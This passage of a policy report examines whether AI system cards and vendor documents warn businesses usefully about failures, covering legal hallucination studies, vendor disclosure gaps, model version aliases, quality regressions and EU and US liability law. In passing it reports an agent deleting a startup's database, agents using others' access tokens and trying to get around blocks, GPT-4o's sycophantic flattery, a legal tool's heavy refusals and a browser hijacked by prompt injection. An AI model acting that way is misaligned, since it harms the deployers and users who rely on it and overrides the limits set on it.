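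Harvey also ran Opus 5 on a private set of tasks. The model met about the same share of criteria, 94.1%, but fully succeeded at only 11.7% of the tasks, half the rate on the public set. The private tasks may have longer checklists, or the missed criteria may be spread over more tasks. Anthropic also used its own version of the testing software, with fewer tools.

The choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of model. Vaquill AI points out that Fable 5 led LegalBench with 88.56%, while the best score on Harvey's leaderboard was 11.25%. LegalBench tests many separate pieces of legal reasoning, while Harvey's leaderboard tests whole tasks. A firm that saw only the LegalBench result would expect a far more capable assistant than one that saw only Harvey's.

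Neither figure measures how often models invent citations. In Harvey's benchmark, the model works from the documents it receives, so finding precedents isn't the main difficulty. A missed criterion could mean a forgotten clause, a wrong date or a false statement, and the overall score doesn't separate them. An invented case might not lower the score if no criterion covered it. Still, most of the documents produced had at least one defect, which gives a firm good reason to review everything.

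### Research tools that search real cases

Legal research companies offered an apparent solution in tools that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a collection of real cases and other legal sources, then passes the most relevant passages to a model, which writes an answer with links to them. Vendors advertised such products as "hallucination-free" or claimed that they avoided hallucinations. A law firm that had read the model developers' warnings was now being told, by a company closer to its own work, that the problem no longer applied.

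Magesh and colleagues tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They put about 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and OpenAI's GPT-4 without a legal database. Some were ordinary research questions, some depended on a particular court or a recent change in the law, and some rested on a false premise, such as asking why a judge had dissented in a case where she hadn't. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

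The legal products hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives that range for tools of this kind. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI were at the lower end and Westlaw's tool was at the upper end, while GPT-4 reached 43%. Searching real cases therefore helped, but much less than the advertising implied. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% but was much less useful, because it refused or gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, so hallucination rates should be read alongside the rates of refused or incomplete answers.

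LexisNexis replied that it had never promised perfection, only that the citations it linked to would be real. That is a defensible reading of its claim, but it covers only nonexistent citations, which a free lookup can catch. Thomson Reuters objected that the questions were unlike those its customers usually ask, and said its own tests had found Westlaw's tool to be about 90% accurate. The objection is partly fair, because the questions with false premises probably raised the error rate above that of daily use. But even the company's own figure means that about one answer in ten had a problem, which is a more useful warning than most system cards give and very different from "hallucination-free".

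The researchers ran these tests in 2024, and the vendors have since changed their products and the models inside them, so the 17% and 33% rates could be badly wrong for a current subscription. In *Farris*, a filing that a lawyer prepared with a Westlaw tool still contained errors, but one case isn't enough to estimate a new rate.

Newer tests mostly examine models rather than the research products that firms buy. In March 2026, *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) described Harvey's collection of US case law research problems that leading models couldn't solve even with web search. Because Harvey chose the problems for that reason, a low score on them is a poor guide to performance in ordinary research, just as results on OpenAI's challenging prompts are a poor guide to performance in ordinary chats. The collection is better suited to tracking whether new models improve.

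Harvey has also tested how well models write whole briefs, using real federal cases. In part of the test, the models could search the Free Law Project's database for case law. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or conceded points the client didn't need to give up. The cases they cited were real, so a firm whose only precaution was to look up every citation would have filed those briefs.

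## Do the warnings reach deployers, and do deployers act on them?

Many warnings in system cards never reach the businesses that need them, because those businesses buy a product rather than a model and read the vendor's documentation instead of the system card. A warning that does get through may describe a model or a setting that has since changed. A deployer can also receive an accurate, current warning and do nothing about it.

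### What product vendors disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what companies had published about 30 prominent agents on the market at the end of 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models, so no vendor in the sample that builds on another company's model had published a system card for its agent.

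The researchers looked for eight items of safety information about each agent, on subjects such as guardrails, evaluations and sandboxing (running an agent where it can't affect other systems). They found nothing public for 44% of these items among chat agents, 60% among browser agents and 66% among enterprise agents, which companies use to automate work such as sales and customer support. Information is therefore missing most often for the products that a business is most likely to use with its own customers.

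Enterprise vendors mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. Many publish certificates such as SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects its customers' data. That certificate shows a retailer whether the vendor takes reasonable care of the retailer's records, but it doesn't measure how often the vendor's AI agent will promise a shopper the wrong refund.

HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets a business create agents by filling in templates. It chooses among OpenAI's models automatically, so a customer might not know which system card to read. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into the product, but doesn't give the method or results. By default, a person must approve an agent's actions, although agents that start automatically can run without approval. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product of the platform and the business,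 each of which can see little of what the other contributed.

Perplexity's web browser Comet shows how a vendor can fail to pass on even the best-documented warning. Model developers publish detailed success rates for prompt injection, and Perplexity has published research on defending against it. But the researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet itself, which acts with very little human involvement. In 2025, security researchers reported several ways to hijack it. A buyer could look up the rate for the underlying model, but it would have been measured in a different browser with different protections.

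In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, lead author Leon Staufer says that many companies "tick the AI safety box by focusing on the large language model underneath". That fairly describes the public record, but the index can't show how much testing vendors do, because its researchers used only public information and didn't test the agents. A vendor may run good tests and show the results to large customers under a confidentiality agreement, but a small business would still be unable to see them. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries and made substantive comments on only four of the 30.

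The index also excludes tools that only write code or only do legal work, so it doesn't cover Cursor or the legal research services. Those vendors, not the companies that had trained the models, created a different problem by advertising safeguards. Cursor's documentation described guardrails against the kind of command that wiped PocketOS's database, and legal research companies promised tools free of hallucinations.

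A deployer who reads both documents has a warning about the model and a reassurance about the product. Giving more weight to the reassurance is reasonable, because it concerns the product they are buying and a good safeguard can reduce the risk. But they need a figure for how much the safeguard reduces the risk, and they need to know whether it is on. Seven of the 13 enterprise agents in the index let customers set up their own guardrails, so a vendor can truthfully say its product "supports guardrails" even if a particular customer has none.

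Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat argue that whoever builds a model into a system is well placed to record what the model card leaves out. They consider the limitations section the most useful to adopters, who can use it to decide where to add checks. A vendor who copied the developer's limitations into its own manual would help a little, but the copy would omit any changes caused by the vendor's own tools and instructions.

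### Names that point to a different model

Software that uses a model sends the model's name with every request. The name may refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version, or to an alias, which the model's developer can redirect to a newer version. If a deployer uses an alias, the system card they read before launch may describe a version they no longer use.

The names don't make the difference obvious. Documentation from Anthropic and Google Cloud gives these rules:

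| Name in the request | What the deployer gets |
|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | One fixed snapshot |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | The newest dated snapshot of version 4.5 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | One fixed snapshot, despite the missing date |
| gemini-2.0-flash | The latest stable version |

The second and third names look alike but behave differently, because Anthropic changed its naming system with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic calls it a "common misconception" that the newer undated names can switch to a different model version. This mistake does little harm, since the model is more stable than the deployer thinks. But a deployer who assumes that an older undated name is fixed could face an unexpected change.

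Claude Code has aliases too, and Anthropic warns that they "update over time". Even on the same day, the alias "fable" selects Fable 5.1 in most sessions but Fable 5 in sessions that go through a service called the Claude apps gateway. Two colleagues who use it can therefore get models with different system cards.

Aliases are useful because a new snapshot often fixes faults that a deployer who never updates would keep. In older documentation, Anthropic suggested aliases for experiments and fixed versions for products, and said it would typically redirect an alias within a week of a new release. A careful deployer could follow this advice and read about each new version before switching. But the vendor often chooses the version, and the deployer never sees the model's name.

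Deployers can't keep a fixed version forever, either. Google released the first version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on May 24, 2024, and retired it exactly a year later. According to Google Cloud, requests for a retired model typically return an error, which is inconvenient but noticeable, whereas an alias changes silently. New deployers may also be unable to choose an older model with a longer record. In September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users and directed new projects to later models (Google, 2026).

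### What developers disclosed after quality fell

Fixing the version doesn't fix everything that affects the output. OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually detailed accounts of three episodes in which their products got worse after release, each with a different cause:

| Episode | What changed | Problem began | Full explanation | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery from GPT-4o | The model, under the same name | April 24, 2025 | May 2, 2025 | 8 |
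| Poor answers from Claude | Software and hardware that run the models | August 5, 2025 | September 17, 2025 | 43 |
| Poor work from Claude Code | Settings and instructions in the product | March 4, 2026 | April 23, 2026 | 50 |

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive actions. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* quotes OpenAI's release notes from the day of the update, which described "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". That description gave readers no way to predict the flattery. Someone using ChatGPT to find weaknesses in a business plan might have believed the model's praise and thought the plan was good.

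In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the sycophantic GPT-4o update and had given too little information in its notes. It promised to explain known limitations with future updates, even small ones. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so better notes would have depended on better tests. OpenAI also wrote that it publishes safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", and that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the previous May, so anyone relying on a launch card was reading about an earlier version of the model.

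Anthropic's problems in 2025 also affected businesses that used its API. On September 9, Anthropic told customers in a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that two bugs had degraded some answers, one of them since August 5. It said that bug had affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Eight days later, Anthropic published a full account that described three bugs. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one of them had affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. The average over the month may well have been small, but a support bot that was busy during that hour would have had a much larger share of its requests affected than the notice suggested.

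A deployer who had specified a fixed snapshot would have been just as exposed. The snapshot was the same, but Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of hardware, and the faults were in how it routed requests and generated text. In a passage that Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company conceded that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Another was that Anthropic protects privacy by limiting its engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback, which makes some faults slower to find.

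The episode in 2026 spared the API but affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork and a toolkit for building agents. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate changes:

1. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium, because long thinking could make the product appear frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
2. On March 26, it introduced a bug into sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but instead did so at every turn, so the model kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
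3. On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic told users about the first change when it made it. Users couldn't have learned about the second from any document, because Anthropic didn't know about it. Anthropic made the third deliberately, after several weeks of testing wrongly suggested that it was harmless. Any benchmark score from the high effort setting was still accurate during those weeks, but it no longer described what most Claude Code users were getting.

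The earliest warning came from other users. On April 16, a week before Anthropic's explanation, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that people were comparing examples online, and that a senior director at the chip company AMD no longer trusted Claude with complex engineering. These complaints were hard to act on. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms varied with the features people used and when they used them. Anthropic had trouble at first distinguishing the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

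A deployer could run its own test tasks every week, but it would need a lot of them to notice a small change. If an agent's success rate fell from 90% to 87%, a deployer would need about 1,800 tasks before the change and another 1,800 after it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the drop from luck by the usual statistical standard. Repeating the same tasks would reduce the number somewhat. A small company can detect a collapse in quality this way, but it depends on the developer to notice slight declines and report them.

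### What readers want from a model card

In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) studied what would make the risk section of a model card useful. They reviewed eight earlier papers, then held design sessions in which 16 experienced AI developers worked with an existing card and redesigned it. The sessions produced five requirements. The section should cover different risks specific to the model, present them clearly, order them by priority, relate them to real uses, and include ways to reduce them.

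These requirements fairly closely match the tests of type, conditions and reach. They don't explicitly include a failure rate, although it's hard to rank risks without some idea of how common they are. Perhaps readers don't ask for rates because they have rarely seen any.

Rao and colleagues review earlier research in which developers considered risk sections ambiguous and too general to guide a decision. In one analysis of about 32,000 model cards, only 39% of the 100 most downloaded had a section on risks and limitations. Someone who found nothing about risk in several popular cards could reasonably stop looking, and would then miss the section when a later card had one.

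They also cite evidence that even researchers and practitioners who know AI well find it difficult to anticipate a system's risks. If specialists struggle to predict a particular failure from a warning like "may produce incorrect output", a car rental company probably can't do it either. This weakens the common defence of general warnings, that deployers can work out the details for their own business.

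The researchers asked the 16 participants to read a card, so these findings show what attentive readers want, but not how many deployers open a card on their own or how much of it they read. The participants were also AI developers, whose needs may differ from those of a retailer choosing a support bot. The same paper's experiments with improved risk sections have a similar limit, because participants had to consult the document to do the task.

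### Why people stop noticing a daily disclaimer

People tend to respond less and less to something that keeps appearing without consequence, which is called habituation. A disclaimer under every answer is almost ideal for producing habituation, because its wording never changes and it appears as often under correct answers as under wrong ones.

People can also come to believe from experience that checking is a waste of time. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are wrong. A conscientious employee who checks 50 answers has about a 60% chance of finding no errors, and will probably start checking less. This leads to overreliance, or accepting output one should have verified. Better models make the problem worse in one respect, because people find fewer errors and so see less reason to keep looking for the rest.

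A warning that appears only when the risk is higher changes the calculation. Imagine 1,000 answers, of which ten are wrong, and a check that takes two minutes:

| Warning | Answers to check | Errors covered | Minutes per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under every answer | 1,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Only under 50 risky answers | 50 | 8 | 12.5 |

The selective warning misses two errors, and employees might trust those two answers more because they carry no warning. But an employee who follows the warning finds a mistake in about one in six of the answers they check, so checking remains worthwhile. A system card could support a warning like this by naming the conditions under which errors are common. If the developer publishes only an overall error rate, the employee has to check every answer or guess which ones to check.

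Good timing and a simple remedy also help, though they may not be enough. After lowering the default effort in Claude Code, Anthropic displayed notices at startup and added a selector that showed the current setting. Users could restore the old behaviour with a short command. This was good communication by the usual standards, since it was specific, actionable and inside the product, but "most users retained the medium effort default".

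Some of those users had surely ignored the notices. Others may have read them and preferred faster answers that used less of their allowance, which was why Anthropic had lowered the default. The company doesn't separate the two groups, so the result is weak evidence that users overlook notices and better evidence that defaults influence which setting they use. When Anthropic raised the default again, users got the higher setting without having to notice the change.

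Vague warnings can fail even with expert readers. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's own testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, so OpenAI launched it, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had given more weight to measurements that missed the problem than to an impression with no number attached. It did so even though it was better placed than a deployer to act on the warning, since it knew the testers, had access to the model and could have delayed the launch.

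### Lawyers' explanations to the courts

Court cases about invented citations provide some of the few public records in which professionals explain why a warning didn't work. The lawyer who did the research in *Mata* told the judge he hadn't known that ChatGPT could make up cases, and Pfefferkorn found the same misunderstanding behind many later filings. The warning either hadn't reached these lawyers or had reached them in a form they didn't connect with their own work.

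A better warning about AI would not have been enough for every lawyer. The Delaware lawyer who got his brief at the last minute would also have needed to know that his colleagues had used AI. No improvement to a system card would have stopped the lawyer in *LeTennier*, who kept filing invented cases after learning of the problem.

These cases probably overstate ignorance, because lawyers facing sanctions look better saying "I didn't know" than "I knew and was too busy to check". Courts punish dishonesty heavily, which should discourage outright lies, but it's hard to disprove a claim about what someone understood.

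### Careless deployers or unusable warnings?

One view is that the information was available and deployers were careless. This view is most convincing for made-up legal citations in 2026. The problem had been in the news for three years by then, and lawyers didn't need an error rate to know that every citation had to exist. New York's failure to fix its chatbot after journalists pointed out specific errors also supports this view.

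The other view, which explains the coding failures better, is that deployers could never have used a warning somewhere in hundreds of pages, with no rate and no remedy. To foresee the deletion at PocketOS from model documentation, Crane would have had to read a system card from a different company than the one that sold him the editor, and give an anecdote in that card more weight than the guardrails described in Cursor's manual.

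Records of who opened a document before an incident would help a little to distinguish the two views. If deployers who had read the warning lost data as often as those who hadn't, the warning probably didn't help much. The comparison would be biased, though, because deployers who read documentation are likely to be more careful in other ways.

A product vendor could run a much better test by randomly dividing its new customers into three groups. The first would get a link to the full system card. The second would get a two-sentence notice with a failure rate and a button for read-only access when they connected the agent to live data. The third would start with read-only access and have to turn it off to let the agent change data. After a month, the vendor would count how many customers in each group still allowed the agent to delete live data.

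Counting customers who restrict access, rather than customers who have accidents, keeps the experiment to a manageable size. If 20% of customers normally restrict access, about 300 customers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. Detecting a fall in accidents from 1% of customers a year to 0.5% would require about 4,700 customers per group and a year of waiting.

If the short notice worked much better than the link, many customers who got only the link would have acted on a usable warning, so it would be hard to call them careless. If the notice made no difference, carelessness would be one explanation, but some customers might have good reasons to give an agent full access. The vendor would have to ask those who kept full access why they did, and check whether they had a backup that the agent couldn't reach.

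## What must deployers be told by law, and who bears the loss?

EU law requires model developers to give information about their models to the companies that build products on them, but this doesn't have to include failure rates. Most businesses that only use the finished product have no right to information from the developer. When something goes wrong, the deployer usually bears the loss, because courts hold it responsible and its contracts limit what it can recover from suppliers.

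### Who has a right to information under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act uses "provider" for both model developers and product vendors. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI model or AI system and puts it on the market under their own name. A vendor that builds a model into its own system is also a "downstream provider". A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system for something other than personal, non-professional activity. If PocketOS had been an EU company, Anthropic would have been the provider of a general-purpose AI model, Cursor's maker the downstream provider, and PocketOS the deployer.

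The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to supply documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. These companies include Cursor's maker but not PocketOS. A law firm has a right to the documentation if it builds its own research tool on a developer's API, because it then counts as a downstream provider as well as a deployer, but not if it only subscribes to a similar tool.

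A vendor can also change a model without taking on the developer's duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that modifies a model becomes its legal provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A legal research company could therefore change how often a model invents cases by training it further on the company's own documents, and have no duty to document the new version.

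### What developers must tell vendors

Developers must keep the documentation up to date, and it must give vendors "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Developers may withhold trade secrets, and free open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" under the Act. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these duties began on August 2, 2025, and enforcement starts on August 2, 2026.

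A good understanding of a model's limitations ought to include how often it fails. The minimum list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* covers items such as intended tasks, the usage policy, the release date, the architecture, the maximum input size, the licence and the training data, but not failure rates. A developer could supply every item without mentioning that the model sometimes deletes data. Regulators can get more information than vendors can, since Article 53 lets them request technical documentation that includes the results of the developer's own evaluations.

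The Commission also offers developers a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item as intended for regulators, vendors or both. Vendors get a description of the architecture (20 words recommended) and up to 300 words on the kinds of system the model can or shouldn't be used in. The

second item comes closest to stating the conditions under which the model fails. A developer could use it to tell vendors to keep the model out of surveillance products, but it is poorly suited to explaining that an agent may look for other people's passwords when its own don't work. The form has no field for test results, error rates or known limitations.

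The form is part of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. The code's most useful commitment for vendors, which is separate from the form, lets them request further information they need to understand the model's limitations in their own products. The developer should normally answer within 14 days. Cursor's maker could ask how many blocks Claude runs into and how many of those it tries to get around. Anthropic might reply that the figure is a trade secret or that Cursor doesn't need it, and vendors only get this information if they think to ask for it.

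Signatories also promise to update their documentation and keep old versions for ten years. That would help an investigator establish how a warning was worded on the day of an incident, but the code only encourages developers to consider publishing the documents. It also doesn't specifically commit them to alert vendors when something important changes.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The code may have caused some of the difference, but more open companies may also have been more likely to sign.

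### The better instructions that the EU postponed

For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the vendor to give deployers instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must state the accuracy a deployer can expect and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also cover human oversight, maintenance and any changes in performance the vendor planned before the initial conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the EU AI Act's requirements.

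Instructions like these would come close to passing all four tests. The vendor of a tool that screens job applications might have to report that the tool classifies 92% of applications correctly, but only 80% of translated ones. An employer could then have a person review the translated applications. But a single accuracy figure can combine trivial errors with serious ones, and a list of planned changes wouldn't include an unexpected change to the underlying model. The vendor would also have to measure accuracy itself or ask the model developer for results, since the developer's own mandatory list doesn't include them.

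According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the requirement to provide these instructions for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the requirement now starts on August 2, 2028.

Even without the delay, Article 13 would have done little to help the deployers in the best-known incidents. It covers high-risk systems, and the high-risk areas include employment, education, credit and critical infrastructure. An ordinary customer service bot or coding editor normally falls outside them, and the category for legal work covers tools for courts rather than law firms. Since August 2026, chatbot vendors have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. That notice might make a customer more careful, but it gives the retailer no information about how often the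 bot will be wrong.

### California's act is mainly for the public

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

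Anyone can read these reports, including deployers, but they are mainly meant to let the public and the state judge whether a developer is managing extreme dangers. The act doesn't require developers to report how often a model invents refund policies or deletes files. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, but an outage at a car rental software company wouldn't qualify. Only the state's attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties, so a deployer can't use them to recover its losses.

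*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the research behind the act, had a wider scope than the act itself. It recommended transparency about "downstream impacts" as well as safety practices, and a system for reporting harms that appear after release. If such a system covered ordinary business failures, it could give deployers the evidence that incident databases now collect mostly from the news.

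The EU and California requirements compare as follows:

| Duty | Intended reader | Failure rate | Conditions | Notice of changes | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XII | Vendors | No | No | No, but the developer must keep documents current | Since August 2025 |
| Code of Practice form | Vendors and regulators | No | Only systems the model shouldn't go into | Version number and date | Voluntary |
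| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Expected accuracy | Yes | Changes planned in advance | From December 2027 |
| California's act | The public | No | General restrictions on use | New report after a substantial modification | Since January 2026 |

### When a safety statement might mislead

Companies can also get into legal trouble over what they choose to publish. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. An inquiry doesn't mean that either company broke the law, but it could test whether a safety statement that accurately describes a company's tests misleads customers if it leaves out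 failures the company knew about.

An earlier FTC case shows why developers might prefer vague statements. In 2025 the agency acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general content. The agency could check Workado's claim because it contained a number. If regulators punish wrong figures but nobody requires figures, developers are safest publishing none.

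### Why the loss usually stays with the deployer

In Jake Moffatt's case over a bereavement fare, Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that a deployer can't avoid liability for a chatbot's wrong answer just because the right one is elsewhere on its site.

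Lawyers are in a similar position. In US federal courts, whoever signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on. A lawyer who cites a case invented by an AI model has broken that duty whether or not the AI company warned them adequately.

A deployer that has paid a customer or a fine could try to recover the money from its suppliers, but the suppliers' contracts make this hard. Developers warn in their terms that output may be inaccurate, and OpenAI and Anthropic have typically capped their liability under standard business terms at about what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, a company that spends $500 a month could recover at most $6,000, even if an outage had cost it $200,000. A deployer that buys through a vendor may have no contract with the developer, and vendors limit their own liability too. ActuIA's *Agents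 IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent.

### Could a deployer sue over a missing warning?

Many US states allow claims for failure to warn. Under the usual rule, a product is defective if a reasonable warning could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the lack of one made the product unreasonably dangerous. The claimant must also show that a better warning would have prevented the harm.

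Suppose PocketOS brought such a claim against Anthropic. The risk was foreseeable, because the card for Opus 4.6 described an agent using someone else's access token. Anthropic could reply that this passage was a warning, and PocketOS could answer that a warning in a system card was no use to someone setting up Cursor. Courts consider whether a warning was clear and prominent, though they sometimes let a supplier rely on an intermediary to pass it on. PocketOS would then have to show that it would have acted on a better warning. That might be difficult, since its founder didn't know that the token in the file could delete anything.

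The claim would probably fail even if PocketOS proved all of this. In most states, a business can't use product liability law to recover purely financial losses such as lost revenue, so it has to rely on its contracts, with their liability caps. PocketOS might argue that deleted data is damaged property, but the law on this is unsettled. Courts also haven't settled how far AI software counts as a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead.

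A lawyer suing over invented citations would face a further problem, because sellers generally don't have to warn about dangers that are common knowledge. A developer could plausibly argue that, after several years of news coverage, every lawyer knows about fake cases. That argument would be harder to make about an agent that borrows passwords.

### What the EU's new liability rules cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud, as a product. The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. Contract terms can't limit the victim's claim.

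Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law, and some are late. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government hadn't yet put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

A company can't use the directive to claim for its own losses, because only natural persons have a right to compensation. The rules also exclude data used for professional purposes, even if the owner uses the same data privately. The introduction to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) adds that purely financial loss doesn't create liability by itself. If a defective AI product caused the loss, these cases would probably turn out as follows:

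| Loss | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A startup loses its customer database | No, the victim is a company and the data is professional |
| A freelancer loses a contact list used for both work and family | No, the data is partly professional |
| A parent loses family photos that had no backup | Yes |
| A traveller overpays because a chatbot invented a fare rule | No, the loss is purely financial |

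A business is more likely to be a defendant under the directive. A company that sells an AI agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if another firm made the agent. The company could try to recover the money from the model's developer after compensating a victim. The developer would escape liability by proving that the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions. This gives developers a reason to warn vendors about specific settings, since a vendor that gave an agent write access against clear advice would struggle to blame the model.

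The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped businesses more, because it would have made it easier for companies as well as individuals to prove that an AI company was at fault. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament now want new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the parts of the Act now in force mainly govern what companies must do, and don't settle who compensates a business after a failure.

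### Would liability produce better warnings?

The argument for liability is that developers and vendors can find out about failures more cheaply than their customers. At present, a developer with a vague system card can leave others to bear most of the cost of an accident. If developers and vendors had to pay for harm that a warning would have prevented, they would have a reason to look for failures and put the warning where a deployer would see it.

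The objection is that lawyers would write the warnings. Adding a sentence to a system card costs almost nothing. If it had a one in 10,000 chance of defeating a $1 million claim, it would be worth $100 to the developer, so developers would fill the card with warnings about remote risks. Readers would spend longer on the card and be more likely to miss the few warnings that mattered to them.

Much depends on whether a company can escape liability just by having given a warning. Suppose that a vendor's agent causes ten accidents a year, each costing $100,000, and that the vendor can choose between two warnings:

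| Warning | Accidents prevented | Vendor saves if any warning defeats a claim | Vendor saves if it pays for every accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence deep in a long document | 0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| A notice with a button for read-only access | 6 | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |

A vendor has no financial reason to build the button if any warning is enough to avoid liability, and the buried sentence gives it no legal protection if it must pay for every accident. Actual law is between these extremes. US courts can find a buried warning inadequate, but a company may still think a long list is its safest defence. A long list helps less under the EU directive, because its introduction states that a manufacturer can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

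The financial filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied are often vague, and companies can be liable for what they write in them. This is the best available evidence that liability makes companies write defensively, but it is weak because the study had no comparison group of companies free from liability.

Liability might also discourage companies from measuring failures, because under the EU directive a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an internal estimate of how often an agent deletes data. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But a developer that never ran an obvious test couldn't use one of the directive's defenses, which requires a manufacturer to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

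None of these EU incentives applies directly to the losses that businesses like PocketOS suffer themselves, so better warnings about those losses depend more on customer demand. Wan and colleagues found that developers that focused on business customers were consistently more transparent than the others, with IBM scoring 95 out of 100 on the index. Business customers may therefore be able to get some information without the threat of a lawsuit. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers like these want to avoid a low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

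## What documentation would close the gaps?

A useful warning would give deployers a measured failure rate for the product they are using, split by the conditions that change it most, with a setting to alter and a date. Developers and researchers have built most of the parts, but rarely put them in one document:

| Missing information | Remedy | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Risk sections based on past incidents | Two research tools, both with user studies |
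| Rate | A forecast before release and the observed rate afterwards | Both in OpenAI's research, forecasts in its system cards |
| Conditions | Results by permission level, tools and task length | Some results in system cards |
| Reach | Short notices, product cards and dated change notices | In use, but rarely with a failure rate |
| All four | A running record of hazards and fixes | A proposal with an invented example |

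### Risk sections from past incidents

Developers often find it hard to imagine how a model will fail. RiskRAG, a tool built by Rao and colleagues, drafts the risk section of a model card from failures that other people have already recorded. Like the legal research tools, it retrieves relevant documents and has a model write from them:

1. It compares a description of the model with 2,672 model cards that have distinct risk sections, and with 649 records from the AI Incident Database.
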